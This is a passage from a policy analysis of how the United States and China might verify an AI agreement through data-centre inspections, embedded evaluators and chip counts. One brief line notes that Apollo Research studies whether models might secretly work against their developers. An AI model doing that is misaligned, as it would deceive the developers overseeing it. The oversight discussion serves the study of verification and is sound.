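Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, considers a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that states give the International Atomic Energy Agency. She rates the feasibility of such an inventory as low for now, because no international body has the power to require one. She expects companies to be more willing to provide one if it stays secret, and suggests the threat of legislation could also persuade them to disclose more.

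The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978, in *Marshall v. Barlow's*, that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry. They can get one without suspecting the owner of anything, by showing that they chose the site under a neutral plan. Courts have allowed some inspections without a warrant in closely regulated trades such as selling firearms, but they probably would not treat AI data centres the same way today.

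Congress followed this distinction in the 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. If a company refuses a routine inspection, the government can seek an administrative warrant. For a challenge inspection it needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause, meaning sworn evidence that gives good reason to expect a violation. The law also lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives the host no such right. The Senate added a condition that samples taken in the United States must not go to foreign laboratories.

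If Congress treated an AI agreement the same way, inspectors could visit randomly chosen data centres fairly easily, but challenge inspections would be harder. If China suspected a hidden training run in Texas, American officials would have to persuade a judge to allow the inspection, perhaps with evidence from Chinese intelligence that Beijing did not want to reveal. The 24-hour deadline in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave little time for this. A president could also use the security exception to close any cluster that does military work to inspectors. A rule against sending records abroad would hinder inspectors less, provided that they could analyse the records on site.

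Congress could avoid some of these disputes by making consent to inspection a condition of something companies want, such as a government contract or permission to build. American export officials have already set this condition for foreign data centre operators that wanted AI chips.

Chinese law gives companies less room to refuse their own government. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, says that regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public in mainland China. But the rules don't give any independent evaluator an ongoing presence inside a laboratory. Beijing could probably make a Chinese company admit foreign inspectors, so inspections in China would depend more on the government's willingness than on the company's.

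### Chemical firms and biotechnology firms

American chemical companies helped to design the inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised negotiators on protecting trade secrets, and companies opened plants for trial inspections. The association then campaigned for the United States to ratify the treaty.

The companies had commercial reasons to help. The treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so American exporters would have lost sales if the United States had not joined. They also wanted the public to stop associating their industry with chemical weapons. Because many of their products were well known, inspectors could often check for banned chemicals without learning how a plant made its permitted ones.

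Drug and biotechnology companies were much less willing to accept visits under a proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. The trade body for American research-based drug companies opposed routine visits and feared they would expose its members' secrets. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, citing risks to national security and to confidential business information. Daley lists the industry's objections as only one of the causes.

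Biotechnology companies had more to lose from a single sample than chemical companies did. Living cells reproduce, so a thief who takes a few cells of a valuable strain may be able to grow as many as needed. A competitor who steals a bottle of an industrial chemical gets only that bottle and some clues about how to make more.

AI weights resemble a biotechnology company's strain, since a thief needs only one copy. If inspectors wanted to examine training, developers would probably object as the biotechnology companies did. Counting chips is closer to a chemical inspection, since the chips are standard products. Developers also depend on imported hardware, so governments could offer the kind of trade incentive that worked for the chemical treaty. But a developer that expects its next model to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars has more to protect than most chemical companies did.

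The chemical companies' trials are the easiest part of this history to copy. AI developers could invite neutral inspectors to practise on a cluster that holds no valuable model, and help write the rules before governments negotiate them. Companies that took part would learn what inspectors need to see, and could use that experience to argue against giving them access to anything else.

### Source code shown to foreign governments

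Some technology companies have let foreign governments inspect closely guarded software. In 2010 the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, where specialists examined the code and equipment it supplied to British networks. The specialists were Huawei employees but held British security clearance, and from 2014 a board chaired by a senior British cyber-security official oversaw their work.

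In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance about Huawei's equipment, partly because the centre could not confirm that the networks were running the code it had read. Inspectors of an AI data centre would have the same difficulty, so some proposals require the operator to submit fingerprints of its training code before a run begins.

The centre did not save Huawei's business. In 2020 Britain banned new purchases of the company's 5G equipment, after American sanctions cut Huawei off from its usual chip suppliers. A company that opens its code to inspectors can still lose its market for reasons unrelated to what the inspectors found.

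Microsoft began letting governments read the source code of Windows in 2003, and China joined the programme that year. Officials could examine the code under controlled conditions to check that it contained no hidden functions. Microsoft had good reason to allow this, because governments were large customers and some were considering open-source software.

Both companies opened their code to a customer to make a sale. An American AI laboratory would gain no sale by admitting a Chinese inspector, who would come from a competitor's country. A training method can also be short enough for an inspector to memorise, whereas reading Windows did little to help anyone replace it, since the program runs to tens of millions of lines and copyright protects it.

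### The evaluators that developers now admit

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have. These "embedded evaluators" would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess how it trains its models (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to this and called it the key step in making it possible to verify any promise to slow down. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

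In October, Anthropic began giving employee-level access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

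This is a substantial concession. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. METR had also shown that it would criticise a company that gave it private information. In a May review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research, METR (2026) found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR takes no payment for such work, according to its *Featured Research*, although developers give it free access to their models.

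Other evaluators have less freedom. At Anthropic's lowest tier of access, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need permission to publish. A middle tier gives them more information and lets them publish without permission. The company has also named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, although the two already run a joint business group. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that a group of evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter, arguing that nobody should evaluate a company with which they have other significant business.

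OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models might secretly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.
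- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own safety tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The evaluators will see some source code, training data and unfinished models, but OpenAI gives them no access to its internal messaging system and limits which employees they can talk to. Zvi notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the main purpose Amodei had described. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the agreements as a retreat. They had a grievance against the company, but the published terms support much of their criticism.

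Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Bank supervisors, however, have legal powers and do not need an invitation. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and could decline to renew the arrangement if they disliked the results.

### The White House accord and state laws

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each promised internal controls, a team to test them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the findings. The accord is voluntary, and Trump described it as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method.

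State laws place some obligations on developers, mostly to disclose information. The Decoder reports that Anthropic supported transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, and that Amodei no longer thinks such bills are enough. He wants the law to require qualified outsiders to test advanced models, and he wants a government agency that can block unacceptable ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

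A developer has a commercial reason to ask for such laws, because they would impose the same costs on its competitors. That makes its support more believable, and suggests that companies might accept wider inspection more readily if it applied to all of them. But a domestic law could bind only companies within its reach, so an American developer would still worry about its Chinese competitors.

### How far company audits are from short-notice inspection

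*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels for judging these arrangements, based on how much auditors see and how much deception they could detect. The dates are the paper's estimates from January 2026, and those for the two highest levels assume large investments soon.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see or do | What could still escape them | When feasible |
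|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Test one system and read limited internal information | Any intentional concealment | Already |
| 2 | Months or more | Interview staff, read safety documents and see records of how the company used its chips | Undeclared training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | Examine all models and any internal process, with continuous monitoring | Tampered monitoring equipment or chips | Possibly early 2027 |
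| 4 | Continuous | Inspect facilities at short notice, test chips for tampering and question staff | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

Only level 4 includes short-notice inspections of buildings. Brundage and colleagues call its findings "treaty-grade" and think cooperation between the United States and China might require it, but they describe it as infeasible today. They recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

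METR's arrangement with Anthropic seems to fall between levels 2 and 3. Its staff have continuing access and can speak with employees, but level 3 would let them examine every model fully, which is hard to do while the architecture is kept secret. OpenAI's agreements are closer to level 1 in length and scope, although the evaluators will see more of the training process than that level requires. The published descriptions of both arrangements cover models, records and staff, but not chip counts or unannounced visits to data centres.

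A developer that opened its data centres would mainly give up control over who sees its secrets and when. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit at level 3 or 4 would cost several million dollars a year, well under 1% of the roughly $3 billion cost of the chips in their example cluster.

### Why a rival's inspector is different

If an American evaluator leaks a secret, the developer can sue, and other companies will stop admitting that evaluator. Anthropic can therefore rely on contracts and reputation to control METR's staff. Neither would deter a foreign intelligence service, because an inspector sent by Beijing could take the same secret home and perhaps be rewarded for it.

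Developers have reason to fear theft. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, and suspect many other cases remain unknown. They also warn that export controls may restrict what a company can show to foreign nationals. An American developer that let Chinese inspectors read its training code might break American law unless Congress or the Commerce Department first made an exception.

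Anthropic's exclusions suggest what a developer would refuse to show inspectors. The company will not show the architecture of its models to six researchers who have desks in its offices, so it is very unlikely to show it to officials from China. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company also treats details of its computing and training as commercially sensitive. It gives evaluators deep access partly to avoid publishing them. Inspectors checking a compute threshold would need some of these details, because they would have to know exactly how much computation a run had used.

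AI developers have let a foreign government and competitors test their models when the access was limited. In 2024 the British and American governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. Britain is a close ally, and its testers measured what the model could do, not how Anthropic had trained it. In the summer of 2025 two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, tested each other's models, but only ones that were already on sale.

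The companies have also publicly asked only for oversight within national borders. In its statement on the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Anthropic asked governments to help outside evaluators examine "developers building in their countries". Amodei wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China but keep its export controls. Zhao told The Indian Express that Amodei's plan includes measures against the theft of model weights, and that Beijing would weigh the plan's competitive effects as well as its safety benefits. A developer that thinks China is likely to steal its model weights won't readily accept Chinese inspectors.

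Beijing would also have little reason to rely on evaluators chosen by American companies. Brundage and colleagues concede that, when the stakes are very high, even a level 3 audit would not satisfy a party that expected the company to cheat at every opportunity. The American and Chinese governments would regard each other's laboratories in much this way.

Developers might be more willing to admit neutral inspectors to count chips and seal measuring equipment, particularly if every competitor had to admit them too. Operators could allow this without opening their customers' files. A government would probably have to compel developers to accept checks on training itself.

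## Whether Washington and Beijing would agree

A government that could compel its developers to admit inspectors might still not want to. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and discussed AI. No known text from these meetings provides for verification or inspection.

### What the three summits produced

The two governments gave different accounts of the Beijing summit in May. China announced that the presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats this omission as an early sign that the two governments were not equally ready for talks. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic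 Stability in Beijing*, finds that they also meant different things by the "strategic stability" they both claimed to have achieved.

By September, Washington's and Beijing's accounts of what they had agreed on AI nearly matched. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints, lists the same two items but calls the technology "super intelligence". It also says that Trump argued for arms control talks between the United States, Russia and China, which the Chinese list omits. Neither list includes a limit on AI or a way to check one. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,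 Berkowitz (2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military operation. In the Chinese account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI. The United States had not published its own account a day after the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The principle Bessent described resembles one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Data-centre inspectors could do little to verify compliance with either principle, because chip counts and training records do not show who approves a military order.

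Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the governments say they want

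Trump has said he does not want new limits on AI. On the day of the Washington talks he wrote, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that China took the same position, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). Xi said that day that AI development should be "always under human control". That would be compatible with a compute threshold, but Xi did not propose one.

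No known statement by either government addresses foreign inspectors in AI data centres. Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *Respect, fairness, reciprocity*. Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, The Straits Times reported. The United States has used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using one of Anthropic's models, Asia Society notes. That would make it hard for Washington to justify letting Chinese officials examine how such a model was trained.

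After the September summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that reciprocity means equal sovereignty with no hierarchy, and that fairness rules out pursuing "unilateral absolute advantages", according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*. He was describing the whole relationship, not AI inspection. His definition of reciprocity would be hard to reconcile with a system like the American end-use checks, in which only one side inspects, but it would not exclude inspections that both countries had to accept on the same terms. American officials also speak of reciprocity, though mostly about trade.

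Analysts disagree about how far the talks can go. After the May summit, Fudan University's AI governance centre called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising (Fudan University, 2026). Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg in November that summits were unlikely to change relations substantively.

### What the two countries' experts have discussed

Chinese and American experts were meeting long before the current official dialogue began. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019. They have also published three reports on AI terms, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). This is useful preparation, since an agreement would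 have to define "AI chip" and "training run" in both languages.

Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, says many experts on both sides share similar concerns about AI. She recommends talks on testing, communication about serious incidents, and steps to build confidence, but does not propose inspections. Her colleague Sun Chenghao expects mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities to be difficult in the near term because of problems with verification and trust, and advises starting with less sensitive subjects. His warning concerns military systems, so it is weaker evidence against counting chips in a commercial data centre.

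The paper by Shih, Song and colleagues deals with verification directly. These exchanges show that experts can work on the subject together, but not that either country's security services would agree with the result.

### Fear of AI and hope of winning

Proponents of inspection expect governments to accept it once they fear AI more than they fear inspectors. There is some evidence of growing fear in China. Anthropic released Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to a limited group. Lizzi Lee, an analyst of the Chinese economy, says in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first suspected American hype, then began to worry that American companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese networks remained exposed.

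That is mainly a fear of what Americans might do with AI. It gives Beijing a reason to want rules on cyberattacks, but also to build a similar model. Fear of losing control of AI would be a stronger reason for inspection, because it applies to a country's own models as well as its rival's. Asia Society expects the official dialogue to start with risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to include loss of control only in the most optimistic case.

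An agreement is also unlikely while either government expects a lasting lead. The Korea Times reported in September that each leader seemed to believe that waiting would help his side. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. Chinese commentators claim that Washington sought AI talks because it was losing ground, and that export controls will only make China more self-sufficient (Asia Times, 2026).

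These claims are weak evidence of what the governments privately believe. Bessent was defending his government's chip controls, and the commentators do not speak for Xi. A lead in chips also may not mean an equal lead in models. Wang's rejection of "absolute advantages" suggests that Beijing might accept parity, although China has an obvious reason to recommend it while it is behind in chips. If a Chinese company trained a leading model entirely on Chinese chips, that might do more than another summit to persuade Washington that its lead would not last.

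### Equal rules for unequal stocks of chips

The United States has far more AI chips than China, so checking the same number in each country would give China less assurance than the United States. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, or about 14 million H100-equivalents based on the March 2026 total. Suppose China has a tenth as much, both countries' chips are H100s, and each government wants a 95% chance of detecting that 10,000 of the other's registered chips are missing. By the sampling formula used earlier, inspectors would have to check about 420 chips in China and 4,200 in the United States. If they checked 420 in each country, they would have only a 26% chance of detecting that the American chips were missing.

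Because the United States has more chips, either Beijing would have to accept less assurance or Washington would have to accept more inspections. The second option seems fairer, since the larger American stock creates the extra work, but Congress might object to Chinese inspectors checking ten times as many chips as American inspectors did. A compute limit on each training run would also affect the two countries differently, because the United States could carry out many more permitted runs at once.

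Washington and Beijing have already agreed to equal terms despite their unequal relationship. In September they endorsed tariff reductions on $30 billion of goods in each direction, though Trump calls their trade "very lopsided". But the first accounts of the Shenzhen meeting gave no date for the reductions to begin.

### Approval at home

The US Senate must approve a treaty by two-thirds of those voting, so 34 senators can block one if all 100 vote. In the 1990s it accepted international inspections of chemical plants, with conditions, but those inspectors did not work for a rival state. The Congress that takes office in January 2027 may be less willing to approve an agreement with China. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Democrats, who gained ground in the November elections, were signalling they would push for stricter export controls on AI chips.

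A president could make an executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president could abandon it more easily than a treaty. The talks Biden's officials opened with China in Geneva in 2024 did not continue after the change of administration. Asia Society says this was mainly because generalist diplomats and White House officials staffed them, without agencies that had both technical knowledge and authority over AI.

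Neither government has fully settled which agency would handle inspections. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, has the most experience of testing advanced models, but it cannot regulate them. The White House forced out its new director after four days in April 2026. The National Security Agency has more influence but would be an awkward choice to host Chinese inspectors because it is an intelligence service. In China, responsibility is spread across the internet regulator, several ministries, the police, the intelligence service and the armed forces, and no body has clear authority to assess the most advanced models.

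Chinese security officials may also be able to obstruct an agreement. Beijing held up purchases of Nvidia's H200 after Washington allowed them, although Chinese AI companies wanted the computing power. Lee sees this as a dispute between officials who fear dependence on American technology and others who want faster development. If the first group can delay chip imports, it could probably delay inspectors too. Xi could overrule it, as Gorbachev overruled the Soviet military and the KGB, but nothing he has said publicly suggests he intends to.

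### Leaving the agreement

A right to withdraw would make signing easier, because neither government would have to trust the other indefinitely. Both seem to prefer short commitments. In September they extended their trade truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

A country that left an AI agreement would still have its data centres. A country that left an arms treaty after giving up its missiles would need time to build new ones, but one that left an AI agreement could start a forbidden training run on the day its obligations ended and finish about three months later. A notice period would therefore help only if inspectors stayed until it ended and the other side could use the time to prepare. Six months' notice would last longer than two such runs.

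The agreement would also have to last long enough to justify the cost of verification equipment, some of which could take years to develop. One solution is a fixed term of several years, with a right to leave early if inspectors find a serious violation or the host keeps them out.

### Countries that host chips for others

Washington and Beijing could begin by inspecting only data centres on their own territory. The rules would then be easy to evade, since American companies operate many data centres abroad, but inspecting those as well would require the consent of each host country.

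Some host countries might welcome neutral inspectors, because hosting them could benefit a government that wants technology from both Washington and Beijing. The two powers are competing for partners in AI, and China announced partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026, according to Asia Times. Other countries may resent rules that two larger powers wrote without them. Sun insists that US-Chinese cooperation should not become a "G2" that runs AI for everyone else.

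Taiwan is the hardest case because its factories make most of the advanced chips that an agreement would track, but Beijing would not want it to sign as a state. Aidan Powers-Riggs, a China analyst writing for DigiChina, argues that any attempt to settle Taiwan's future without its support would put the world economy at risk. The United States and China could start with chips already installed in their own data centres, which would postpone the problem but leave new production outside the agreement.

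### From incident reports to inspections

Asia Society expects the official dialogue to take at least one to two years and to produce a set of limited measures rather than one arms control treaty. The governments could move from what they have already agreed on to regular inspections in five steps.

| Step | What each government would do | What the other would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Report agreed kinds of AI accident within a fixed time | What went wrong and whether the danger is over |
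| Exchanged declarations | List its largest data centres | Their locations and power supply |
| Invited visits | Show officials a commercial site of its choice | The type and number of chips there |
| Trial at one site each | Admit neutral inspectors for 90 days, with an observer from the other country | Whether the declared computing matches the measurements |
| Quotas | Accept a few inspections a year that it cannot refuse | Whether suspected sites are what the host claims |

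Washington and Beijing would need to agree on what counts as an incident before a channel for reporting incidents could be of much use. They could start with a narrow definition, such as an AI system breaking into computers in the other country without its operator's permission. Each government would name an office to send and receive notices, and would report an incident within, say, 24 hours of discovering it. Prompt and accurate notices would build some confidence, although a government could still hide an accident that the other had no means of detecting.

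Declarations could begin with sites that draw more than 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 100,000 H100s. Sites of this size are hard to hide, so listing them would reveal little. Each government could compare the other's list with its own intelligence. If a site it knew about were missing, the government would have to decide whether to raise the omission, because asking might reveal how it had found the site.

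An invited visit would give officials practice with escorts, visas and chip counts, but it would prove almost nothing about the rest of the country, because the host would choose a site with little to hide. The trial would be a more serious test, because inspectors would check a declared training run and each government could learn how much the measurements revealed.

The last step would be the hardest, because the host would no longer choose which site was inspected. A limit of three inspections a year, as in the Stockholm agreement of 1986, would restrict how much the host had to reveal. By then, both governments would have evidence from the trials about what inspectors could find and what they might learn by accident.

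This sequence could be too slow. Trump has about two years left in office, so a dialogue of that length would leave the site trials to his successor. By then, better algorithms would also have weakened any compute threshold. Governments might also stop at incident notices and present them as a success. To reduce these risks, they could agree on dates for the later steps at the start and develop the inspection equipment in the meantime. They could adopt national safety rules of the kind Sheehan proposes without waiting for any of this.

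The first convincing sign that Washington and Beijing were moving towards agreement would be an invitation to visit a named data centre, followed by statements from both governments that visiting officials had counted the chips. This would be stronger evidence than another promise to cooperate, because each government would have had to overcome objections from its own security agencies. An earlier sign might be the US Commerce Department creating an exception to its export controls so that foreign inspectors could see restricted technology. The Chinese equivalent would be naming an agency with the authority to admit inspectors and answer their questions.
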